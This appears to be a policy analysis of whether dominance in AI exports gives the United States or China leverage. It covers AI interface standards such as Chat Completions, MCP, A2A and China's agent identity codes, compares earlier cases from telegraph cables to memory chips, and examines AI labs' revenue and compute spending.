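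A government could avoid the problem by never cutting anyone off, but then nobody could be sure that its leverage existed. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the concept in terms of a bargaining advantage. Evidence of that advantage would be a deal that came out differently because one side depended on the other, but a government that gives way for this reason will rarely admit it.

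The best example in AI is still the Emirati company G42, which reportedly cut its Chinese ties while it was seeking American technology. The United States had leverage because it controlled something G42 wanted, and it did not have to take anything away. Using leverage this way may be less damaging than a sudden cutoff, since the customer gets something in return, though G42 had to wait a long time for it.

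### Proof of dependence, or proof that it erodes

Many people concluded from the June shutoff that the world depends on Washington for the best AI. Foreign governments had no say in when the models went off or came back. Ross Douthat, in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), foresaw an American government controlling the on-off switch for models that whole economies run on. In October, Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues called the episode a stark reminder of how much access depends on the whims of the US government (*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). They advise foreign governments to look for chokepoints of their own in the supply chain, so that the United States would be reluctant to cut them off.

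Graylin and Rosenwasser draw the opposite lesson about American power, because they expect the order to push foreign customers towards open and mostly Chinese alternatives. They point out that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". This advice suits Palantir's business, since it sells software that customers can combine with such models, but customers may still follow it.

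The two readings are compatible, because dependence can be real in June and smaller a few years later. It will probably shrink faster for models than for chips. A company can keep a second model ready for little money, so fear of another cutoff could weaken American leverage over ordinary model users within months. Replacing American chips would take most countries many years, if they managed it at all. A French bank that drops Fable and runs Kimi on its own Nvidia chips no longer has to worry about Washington switching off its model, but it will still need an American company's permission, and perhaps the Commerce Department's, to buy more chips.

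## Whether AI interface standards give a country power

The White House predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and benefit from doing so. If this is right, a country could keep some influence even when customers can easily replace its models, because the replacements would still follow its standards.

A de facto standard is whatever most people use, like the QWERTY keyboard. A formal standard is one that a recognised body has adopted by an agreed procedure. The main bodies are ISO, its electrical counterpart the IEC, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Their standards are generally voluntary, and people sometimes ignore them. In the 1980s, for example, governments backed ISO's networking protocols, but the internet's protocols became dominant instead. Formal standards still matter for trade, because World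 Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

The most widely used AI interfaces, the formats in which programs exchange requests and answers, are de facto standards that American companies wrote.

### OpenAI's interface and its imitators

To use a model over the internet, a program sends a request containing the model's name and the user's text, and receives a reply in a fixed format. Most other suppliers copied Chat Completions, the format OpenAI designed. TanStack's *OpenAI-Compatible Adapter*, a guide for web developers, describes it as the format that "virtually every compatible provider implements".

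OpenAI alone decides how its Chat Completions interface works on its own service, but it cannot make companies that copy the interface follow its changes. It would also struggle to charge them, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use.

In January 2026 OpenAI released Open Responses, a shared specification based on its newer format, Responses. It is meant to let developers switch between proprietary and open models without rewriting their code (InfoQ, *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows*, 2026). Its listed contributors include Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Hugging Face. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it for free (Ecosyste.ms, *openresponses*, 2026). The developer Willison welcomed the project but had hoped it would use the older format, because so many products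 had already cloned that one (*Open Responses*, 2026).

Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks usually resist compatibility, so it is odd for a market leader to help its customers leave. OpenAI may have expected rivals to copy one of its formats anyway, and preferred that they copy the one it had designed for its newer models.

This interface has barely started to become a formal standard. Three engineers at Red Hat and Verizon used it as the reference for a draft proposal to the internet's standards community, *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2026). But anyone can submit such a draft, and this one was meant only to be informational and was due to expire in September 2026.

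### Replacing an American model with a Chinese one

DeepSeek's *Your First API Call* tells developers to install OpenAI's own software library and point it at DeepSeek. A company that has built a customer service program on an OpenAI model would change three settings:

| Part of the program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | OpenAI's | OpenAI's |
| Server address | OpenAI's | DeepSeek's |
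| Access key | Issued by OpenAI | Issued by DeepSeek |
| Model name | An OpenAI model | deepseek-v4-pro |
| Everything else | The company's own code | The same code |

DeepSeek also copies Anthropic's interface. Its server answers requests for Claude Opus models with deepseek-v4-pro, according to DeepSeek's *使用 Anthropic API*, so customers don't even have to change the model's name. A programmer can therefore keep using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while paying DeepSeek for the model behind it.

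Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for an American model, and a Chinese model that does the job equally well would cost $40,000. Over the company's two-year planning period, switching would save $120,000 before switching costs. If the company had to spend $150,000 rewriting its software, it would stay with the American model. If a shared interface cut that cost to $10,000, it would save $110,000 by switching. Wider adoption of OpenAI's interface therefore makes it cheaper for OpenAI's customers to move to a competitor.

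Switching models is often harder than this. Anthropic also accepts requests from OpenAI's library, but it directs customers to its own interface for features such as prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper to process. The new model may also follow a company's old instructions less well, so the company has to test it. Moving from DeepSeek to an American model is just as easy as moving the other way. The shared format makes price and quality matter more, which helps whichever country has the better or cheaper models.

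### The Model Context Protocol

A model also needs a way to reach calendars, databases and other tools. If 20 AI applications each need a separate connection to each of 50 tools, developers must build 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, they build 70, one for each application and each tool. Anthropic published one such protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

Developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits almost half a billion times a month by July 2026, according to *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Many of those downloads must be automated repeats, so the number of users is far smaller. A standard for government agencies on the Australian Government Architecture site describes the protocol as widely adopted.

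Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The Stack reported that eight companies, all American, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. Huawei and Lenovo joined at a lower level in February 2026, when the foundation had 146 members and an Amazon employee became chair of its board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

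Paying members do not get a vote on the Model Context Protocol itself. Under its governance rules, two lead maintainers can veto any technical decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules, and the changes need approval from both a Linux Foundation company and two-thirds of the core maintainers. Seats belong to individuals rather than employers, but one lead maintainer, Den Delimarsky, worked at Anthropic when he took the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the other, David Soria Parra, helped create the protocol there.

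Anthropic's staff have a lot of say over the future of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but they can't keep anyone from using it. The specification is public and new contributions come under the Apache licence, so there is no fee. Even Huawei, which the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2019, is now a member of the foundation that hosts the protocol.

### Agent2Agent on Chinese phones

Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could give each other work. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read before sending it tasks. Google soon gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, and IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open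 agentic stack* (2026), and Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds support it. Like MCP, it is free to use.

Huawei has made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant, Celia, to work with apps, and WeChat is connecting to Celia through it. Google earns nothing when a Huawei phone uses the protocol to place a call through WeChat, and it cannot block the call. Neither the phone nor the app has to use an American model. Huawei's use of an American standard therefore gives the United States no obvious power over the product.

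### China's identity codes

In June 2026 China published its own standards for connecting agents, which cover much of what MCP and A2A do. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, calls the new protocol AIP. A state institute led the drafting with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others, according to Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). Huawei and China Telecom were also among about 27 organisations approved in December 2025 to test the protocol. Huawei is thus supporting both the Chinese and American approaches.

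China's industry ministry says that MCP and A2A have not produced an international consensus and don't fully meet the industry's needs. *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, 2026), its explanation of the Chinese standards, describes a different design in which registration providers give every agent a unique identity code and can later suspend or revoke its account. Agents must check each other's identity before they interact, so an agent with a revoked code would presumably be unable to work with any agent that follows the rules.

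The standards are only guidance for now, but SESEC reports that China plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials, and that every agent operating in China may soon need one. A registrar would then be a hub of the kind Farrell and Newman describe. It would have the legal power to exclude users, which the American protocols do not provide.

China tried to impose such a standard in 2003, when it ordered Wi-Fi equipment makers to adopt WAPI, a Chinese security standard that foreign companies could obtain only through Chinese partners. It suspended the order the next year after American objections, and ISO rejected WAPI in 2006. China's market is much larger now, so foreign companies might be more willing to comply, at least for the products they sell there.

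### Why mobile telephony was different

A company can't make a 5G phone without using other companies' patented inventions. A patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can follow the standard without infringing it. Standards bodies ask the owners of these patents to promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and the owners then collect royalties from everyone who makes the product. European companies earned money this way from GSM, an earlier mobile standard.

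In 2021 Huawei said it would charge at most $2.50 in patent royalties for each 5G phone. A manufacturer that sells 100 million phones could owe Huawei up to $250 million, even if it buys nothing else from the company. OpenAI, by contrast, gets no money when a customer uses its interface to reach DeepSeek.

| Standard | Who controls new versions | Does the author collect royalties? | Who can shut out a user? |
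|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | OpenAI, on its own service only | No | Nobody |
| MCP | Lead and core maintainers | No | Nobody |
| A2A | A project at the Agentic AI Foundation | No | Nobody |
| China's identity codes | Chinese authorities | None announced | Registration providers |
| 5G | An international group of telecoms organisations | Yes, through patents | A court, if the user won't pay |

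Even in telephony, patents are more useful for earning income than for coercion, because an owner that has promised to license them on fair terms can't simply refuse a customer who is willing to pay.

Using the AI protocols could still become expensive. Under the Apache licence, contributors allow free use of any patents they hold that their contributions rely on. A company that has never contributed makes no such promise and could claim that MCP or A2A infringes one of its patents.

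### Influence without exclusion

The people who write a protocol know early what will change. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that Cloudflare's agent software already supported MCP's July 2026 version on the day of its release. But the project's rules require its maintainers to record their decisions and discussions openly. An engineer in Shenzhen can follow those records, so the insiders' advantage is probably a matter of weeks.

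Control over later versions matters more. The July release removed the opening exchange between programs that earlier versions relied on, so developers now have to adapt. Soria Parra and Delimarsky promised at least twelve months' notice before removing features in future. Anyone who dislikes a change can copy the protocol and develop it separately, but their version will gradually become incompatible with everyone else's. The maintainers' power comes from users' need to stay compatible with each other, and the maintainers would lose it if they angered enough users.

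Default settings mainly benefit companies. OpenAI's library sends requests to OpenAI unless a developer changes the address, and some developers will never think to change it.

Security assumptions matter more politically. Kale, who builds agent systems for businesses, argues that the July release moved much of the responsibility for security from the protocol to the developers who use it. A large bank can probably manage this, but a small country's tax office may not have the staff. China's design relies on registrars instead, which could be easier for the tax office but would let whoever controls the registrars track agents and cut them off. A government that adopts either system also accepts its assumptions about whom to trust. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity as a priority, so these choices are still open.

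### Standards bodies and the United Nations

The American government mostly lets companies write AI interface standards. NIST, its standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to hold technical meetings, support open protocols and fund research on agent identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as one aim, and NIST also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies.

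China's approach is more centralised. Zhu's *智能体互联首套国家级标准体系发布，AI进入“协同时代* (2026) reports that officials are coordinating 146 national AI standards projects. On 17 July 2026 China's internet regulator called for open, non-discriminatory international standards for agents and for countries to recognise each other's protocols (full text in Yicai's *《智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议》发布*, 2026). SESEC thinks China will very likely develop its agent protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, the IEC and the ITU.

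The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched that same week, had 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. By November China had ratified the agreement and its Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a post by the independent writer Mchunu (2026). The ministry says the organisation will focus on practical cooperation and building skills in the Global South. Any influence on interfaces would probably be indirect, for example if officials who trained on Chinese systems later asked for them in government contracts.

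At the four-yearly conference of the UN's ITU, held in Doha in November 2026, 179 countries reached agreements on subjects including AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). AI standards are among the ITU's priorities for the next four years (CircleID, *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*). The members re-elected its American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). Her re-election is good for America's standing at the ITU, but the member states decide what it does.

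*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) urges Washington to overcome its wariness of such forums. It predicts that the spread of Chinese rules will make exporting easier for Chinese developers and more expensive for American ones. This is plausible for rules about training data, permitted content and registration, because foreign governments can write those into law and companies may then have to change their products. The paper also warns that cheap Chinese open models could entrench Chinese standards. For interfaces, the evidence so far suggests the opposite, because DeepSeek's growth gives developers another reason to write programs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats.

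### When the argument holds

Setting a standard gives a country power over others if following it requires something the country can withhold or charge for, such as a patent licence or a place on a register. American companies gave their interfaces away without keeping anything of this kind. The White House is right that a large ecosystem can produce global standards, but those standards don't automatically bring the economic and security benefits it expects.

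China's identity codes could meet the condition inside China once they are mandatory. Beijing would have the same power abroad only if other governments required the codes and accepted registrars that China controls. It could not use the standard against a country that copied the design but ran its own register.

Standards can also help a country's exporters even when the country has no power to exclude others. This happens when foreign law requires something those exporters already do and their competitors would have to pay to adopt. Differences between model interfaces cost too little to fix for this to matter much, but a compulsory registration system could be expensive for outsiders. America's security interest in open protocols is therefore largely defensive. As long as these protocols remain the usual choice outside China, other governments will find it harder to put a register they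 control between American AI agents and their foreign customers.

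## What past dominance in technology exports gave its holders

The adoption-first view is partly a prediction about what a large export share will bring, and earlier technologies offer a rough test of it. Britain, the United States, Europe and Japan have each supplied much of the world with something it relied on: telegraph cables, a payment system, satellite navigation, a mobile phone standard, memory chips and commercial satellites. For each technology, the useful questions are how large the share was, what made it hard to replace, whether the government used it, what that achieved, and how long it lasted.

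### Britain's telegraph cables

British-controlled cables carried about 65 percent of telegraph messages in 1900, according to *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026), a draft paper based on records of every known international undersea cable since 1850. Counts of Britain's share of the cables themselves vary. *All-Red Line* (IndraStra, 2015) says British companies had two-thirds of the world's cables in 1892. According to a count from about the same time on the website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications, private companies, "nearly all British", had 90 percent of the total length.

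Calling the cables "British" is imprecise, because most belonged to private multinational companies with headquarters in London, and many of these were really Anglo-American, as Tworek (2016) points out in *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network*. The British government controlled who could land a cable on British territory but did not run the companies.

Britain's telegraph cable network was hard to copy because British companies had started early, could borrow cheaply and owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships in 1896. It was also hard to disable. A British defence committee calculated in 1911 that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, according to Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One*.

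Germany was much easier to isolate. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, the cable ship Alert cut Germany's cables to the United States (Ashdown 2021, *CS Alert*). Cutting them required a ship and a navy rather than a large market share. The United States had cut Spain's cables to Cuba in 1898, even though Britain dominated the industry.

Britain's share mattered more for intercepting German messages, which now had to travel over other countries' lines, many of them through London. The American embassy in Berlin forwarded encrypted German diplomatic messages to Washington on American cables, and British naval codebreakers were secretly reading this traffic. In early 1917 they found a message in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered to help Mexico recover territory from the United States if Mexico joined the war on Germany's side. Britain gave the text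 to the American ambassador, and American newspapers published it on 1 March.

The historian Thomas Boghardt found that the Zimmermann telegram changed few minds and that President Wilson asked for war because of German submarine attacks, according to Ehrman's review of *The Zimmermann Telegram* (2013). If Boghardt is right, the cables gave Britain excellent intelligence but had much less effect on American policy than in the popular story, in which the telegram helped bring America into the war.

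British control also alienated neutral Americans. Rielage's review of Winkler's *Nexus* (2009), a history of American wartime communications, describes how Britain used commercial information from intercepted telegrams to help its own traders, often at American expense. British control of raw materials hampered American attempts to build a rival cable network, so the US Navy turned to radio and ended the war with the largest radio network in the world. In 1921 an American naval vessel fired on a ship trying to land a foreign-controlled cable near Miami.

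Other countries had been trying to stop relying on British cables since the Boer War of 1899–1902, when Britain censored telegrams from South Africa. France, Germany and the United States all built much more cable between 1899 and 1913, often on routes that Britain dominated. Porcellacchia and colleagues find a similar pattern over the whole period since 1850. When global military threats rose by one standard deviation, countries built about 47 percent more new cable if they were on good terms with the dominant cable power, and about 122 percent more if they were on bad terms with it. The correlation doesn't establish motive, but German and French officials wrote at the time that they wanted independence from Britain.

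Britain cut Germany's new cables in 1914. Germany had also built wireless stations in its colonies, and these became early targets for Allied forces, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Britain's behaviour in the Boer War drove other countries to build alternatives, as Farrell and Newman's theory would predict, but 15 years later Britain could still isolate its main rival.

Radio did more lasting damage to Britain's position. The historian Daniel Headrick, quoted in Scroll.in, says all the great powers helped develop it in the hope of escaping foreign cables. Government contracts supplied 70 to 80 percent of the early revenue of Telefunken, the German wireless company. Many of these contracts were for warships' radios, but Tworek argues that fear of British cables, based partly on mistaken ideas about who controlled them, drove much of Germany's investment. Cheap shortwave radio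 arrived in the 1920s and, together with the Depression, almost bankrupted the cable companies. Britain had dominated the industry for about 60 years. It still owned 42.7 percent of the world's cables in 1923, but shortwave soon made that share worth far less.

### Dollar payments and SWIFT

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money. Most dollar payments between banks go through accounts in the United States, which gives the US government legal power over those payments. The dollar was on one side of 88 percent of currency trades in April 2022, according to the Bank for International Settlements. A bank can't easily leave SWIFT or the dollar payment system while the banks it deals with still use them.

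In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks. As a Belgian cooperative, it acted under European Union law, although the US Congress had also threatened it with penalties. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The EU's oil embargo and American penalties on other buyers contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall the disconnection caused. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

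This is the clearest political concession in any of the six cases. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and this time Iran responded by enriching more uranium. American control over dollar payments was as strong as before, but Europe no longer supported the policy and Iran had less reason to believe that a concession would bring lasting relief.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks. They initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank because Europe used them to pay for Russian energy. In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. High energy prices helped keep the decline below 2 percent, and the war continued. Russia had also prepared by building its own bank messaging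 system after the first threats in 2014 to disconnect it from SWIFT, and it later moved much of its trade into Chinese yuan.

The dollar has held its position since the 1940s. Its share of the world's foreign exchange reserves fell from about 70 percent in 2000 to just under 60 percent in 2022, but most of that decline came before the sanctions on Russia.

### GPS

Around 2000, nearly everyone with satellite navigation used the American military's Global Positioning System (GPS). Russia had a rival, GLONASS, but had let it decay. Replacing GPS meant launching about two dozen satellites and maintaining them indefinitely.

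The US government provides the GPS signal free to anyone with a receiver. GPS is a poor tool of coercion because the United States can't disconnect one foreign user the way SWIFT can disconnect a bank. It can jam or degrade the signal over an area, but this affects everyone there, including its allies. Until May 2000, it deliberately degraded the civilian signal worldwide, causing errors of up to about 100 metres.

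Two well-known stories describe more selective use. Indian accounts say Washington refused to provide GPS data during India's 1999 conflict with Pakistan in Kargil, and a Chinese officer blamed GPS for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996. The evidence for both stories is thin, but China and India still built their own satellite navigation systems. So did the European Union, whose Galileo cost about €10 billion before it began service in 2016. China completed its BeiDou system in 2020. Fear of a cutoff was enough to justify the expense, much as German fears about British cables had been.

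Many phones now use several satellite navigation systems at once. The United States has therefore lost its near-monopoly without losing many users, and a user whose phone loses GPS may not notice. The United States has gained mainly from its own use of GPS, in weapons and in business. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in economic benefits since the 1980s. The country would have received most of that even if no one abroad had bought a receiver.

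### GSM and Nokia

European telephone authorities began planning a common digital mobile standard, GSM, in 1982, and a Finnish operator opened the first commercial network in 1991. By the mid-2000s GSM served about four-fifths of the world's mobile connections. The Finnish company Nokia sold around 40 percent of all mobile phones at its peak in 2007 and 2008.

Switching to another standard would have been very expensive for an operator that had built a GSM network, but a customer could leave Nokia in a minute by moving a SIM card to another company's phone. GSM's success created an enormous market for Nokia but also made its phones easy to replace, just as the popularity of OpenAI's interface makes its models easier to replace.

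Finland gained income from Nokia, which accounted for about 4 percent of the country's GDP in 2000 and roughly a fifth of its exports. No government seems to have won a concession by threatening to withhold Nokia's phones. European governments had some influence through the GSM standard, though they could hardly have used it to exclude anyone. The standard included a deliberately weak form of encryption for export outside Europe, which made calls easier to intercept.

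Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and phones running Google's Android followed a year later. Customers began choosing phones for their touchscreens and applications, and Nokia's software handled both poorly. Nokia had been the largest phone maker since 1998, but Samsung overtook it in 2012, and in 2013 Nokia agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft for €5.4 billion. In about six years, the newer technology had stripped Nokia's market share of most of its value. Companies that owned GSM patents or made GSM network equipment did better, because smartphones still needed networks.

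### Japan's chips and electronics

In the second half of the 1980s Japanese companies sold roughly three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. The chips were cheap and reliable, and several American companies had stopped making DRAM because they could not compete. Japanese companies also made most of the world's video recorders.

In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), written with Sony's chairman, Akio Morita, the nationalist politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that Japan's chip industry gave it power, because Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Japan's government never tried this. Japan relied on the United States for its defence and as its largest export market.

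Countries that imported Japanese electronics put pressure on Japan. In 1982 France required every imported video recorder to pass through a small customs office in Poitiers, and the next year Japan agreed to limit its exports of recorders to Europe. In the semiconductor agreement of September 1986, Japan promised the United States that it would stop its companies from selling chips below cost. A side letter recorded an expectation that foreign companies would get 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years. In 1987 the United States decided that Japan was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

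Foreign companies reached the 20 percent target at the end of 1992, but the agreement was less successful at restoring American memory production. Kenneth Flamm argues in *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996) that the agreement encouraged Japanese companies to limit output, which raised prices for American computer makers. High prices also helped South Korean newcomers, and Samsung was the largest DRAM maker by the early 1990s. Japan's lead had lasted about 15 years. Its last big DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012.

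As Jeffrey Ding emphasises, Japan's lead in these industries did not make it the leading economic power either. The lead did earn Japan a great deal of money while it lasted.

### American satellites after 1999

American companies built most of the world's commercial communications satellites in the 1990s, and customers sometimes launched them on cheap Chinese rockets. After several launches failed, American engineers helped investigate, and Congress concluded that their advice could improve Chinese missiles. From March 1999 the law treated commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, which made licensing slow for every foreign buyer, including allies.

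The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied against the rules, put the American share of satellite exports at 73 percent in 1995 and 25 percent in 2005. The rules can't account for all of this drop. The comparison starts four years before they took effect, demand for satellites collapsed when the telecoms boom ended, and the world orders so few large satellites that a handful of contracts can change the shares. But the rules clearly moved some business abroad. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without controlled American parts and sold several to customers who launched them from China.

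The rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets, as intended, but did not prevent China from developing a large space programme. In 2013, Congress allowed the government to relax them for most countries, but not China. American companies have since recovered in the overall satellite business by developing new technology, and Porcellacchia and colleagues find that America's share of satellite ownership has risen steadily.

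### What separated power from income

| Case | Share at or near its peak | Why it was hard to replace | How the government used it | What it gained | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cables | 65% of telegraph messages | Ships, capital, landing places | Cut, censored and read messages | Isolation of Germany, intelligence | About 60 years |
| Dollar and SWIFT | 88% of currency trades involve dollars | Other banks use them | Exclusion and frozen assets | Helped win the 2015 Iran deal; did not stop Russia | Since the 1940s |
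| GPS | Nearly all civilian users | Cost of satellites | Degraded the civilian signal until 2000 | Military and economic use, little leverage | About 20 years without a full rival |
| GSM and Nokia | 80% of connections; 40% of phones | Networks were, phones weren't | Weak encryption for export | Income | Nokia: 14 years |
| Japanese memory chips | About 75% of DRAM | Quality and price, for a time | It didn't | Income | About 15 years |
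| American satellites | 73% of exports | Experience, but Europe also built them | Restricted sales | Fewer Chinese launches, lost sales | Fell within a decade |

Britain and the United States gained coercive power from services that others had to keep using. Every telegram or dollar payment passes through a system, and the government with power over that system can read or stop it. A supplier of goods such as Nokia phones or Japanese memory chips can threaten only to withhold future sales, because buyers keep what they have already bought.

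GPS is a running service too, but it gave the United States little leverage because Washington could not easily exclude particular users. Even where a supplier can exclude users, its share of traffic can overstate its leverage. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of international data now passes through at least one cable with an American owner. In their model, an American embargo would do the most harm in Central and South America, where there are few other routes. A country with spare capacity elsewhere could lose little from an embargo, even if it routed most of its data over American cables.

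Cloud services and closed AI models resemble cables and payment systems more than phones. Chips already in a customer's data centre are closer to Japanese memory chips, though Nvidia's customers would probably wait longer for a substitute than Japan's did. A free protocol such as MCP or A2A looks most like GPS.

### Cases that fit badly

SWIFT is an imperfect example of American export dominance because it is Belgian, Washington needed European help to use it, and much of America's power came from the dollar. The cables are also an imperfect example, because Britain's most dramatic act, cutting Germany's lines, depended on its navy. The satellite rules were meant to provide security by controlling exports of a finished good. They partly worked, but American companies lost sales to countries that were no threat.

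The Dutch company ASML, which is not among the six cases, also fits the pattern poorly. It sells finished machines, but it is the only maker of the equipment that prints the most advanced chips, and refusing to sell that equipment to China has had serious effects. So a finished good can give power if nobody else makes it and buyers keep needing new ones. The Dutch government restricted those sales largely because the United States urged it to, which suggests that the country with the chokepoint may not be the one that decides how to use it.

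### What six cases can show

Six cases are too few to separate the possible causes. Three factors seem important: whether the product is a running service, whether users lack a good substitute, and whether the supplier's country is a leading military power. These factors can combine in eight ways, and the six cases cover only three. Cables, dollar payments and early GPS had all three factors, Nokia and Japanese memory had none, and American satellites had only the last. Britain and America might have gained power because they ran services, or because they were already powerful enough to exploit whatever their companies sold.

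A fairer sample would include small countries that provide indispensable services. Belgium is the closest example, since it hosts SWIFT and Euroclear, the company that holds most of Russia's frozen reserves. Belgium has gained little obvious power of its own from hosting them, which is weak evidence that military and economic strength matter.

These cases are also famous, and people remember cut cables and frozen reserves better than the concessions governments quietly made to avoid them. The sample could therefore understate suppliers' influence, but it could also overstate it, because historians rarely write about the many exporters who dominated a market for years without any political consequence.

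Japan's experience shows that a large share of an important technology does not guarantee power over the buyers. Japan had about three-quarters of the memory chip market, and its customer still dictated terms to it. But the sample is too small to estimate the odds that American or Chinese AI exports will bring such power, or how long it would last. The cable companies had decades before shortwave radio undercut them, while Nokia had about six years from the first iPhone to the sale of its phone business.

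## Whether global revenue pays for the frontier

Nokia and Japan's memory-chip makers earned their countries a lot of money but little power over other countries. In AI the money might matter more, because a laboratory can spend it on its next model. If revenue from foreign customers funds frontier development, the adoption-first and frontier-first views mostly lead to the same recommendations, since a country that loses market share will later lose its lead in capability.

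Anthropic makes part of this argument in *2028*. It credits American laboratories with a "colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing" and says Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough computing power. But a laboratory can raise financing from investors before it has many customers, at home or abroad.

### From a sale to a better model

The loop begins when a customer pays to use a model. The laboratory pays for the computing needed to answer the customer's queries and pays any reseller its share. It can spend what remains, its margin, on chips for research and training. Those chips help it build a better model, which attracts more customers.

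Anthropic's margin on each sale looks healthy. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so computing power for customers cost at most 18 cents of each dollar. But revenue overstates what Anthropic has left to spend, because cloud companies that resell its models also take a share, which Anthropic records as a marketing cost (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*).

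OpenAI keeps less of each dollar. Its cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion, according to TechSpot, or 57 cents per dollar of sales. Most of that cost probably came from answering queries.

Competition can shrink these margins. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (PitchBook, 2026) reports that some suppliers at the cheap end of the market charge less than it costs to serve the customer and borrow to cover the difference. Winning foreign customers this way leaves a laboratory with less money for research.

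The supply of chips also limits what a laboratory can buy. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by the same author, finds that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The two companies must therefore be taking a larger share of the world's chips, paying more for them, or both.

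*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing contracts, which the company says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. Sacra's *Anthropic* calculates that revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in one quarter. During a shortage, new customers also compete with research for the chips a laboratory already has, because a chip can't answer queries and train a model at the same time.

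More chips also bring diminishing returns. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Under this formula, a laboratory that doubles its research computing while keeping the same staff speeds up its software progress by 37 percent. The formula is one plausible guess, and it leaves out the direct benefit of training larger models.

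Better models do seem to increase sales. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's. If that is right, customers move to more capable models within months, though they can leave just as quickly.

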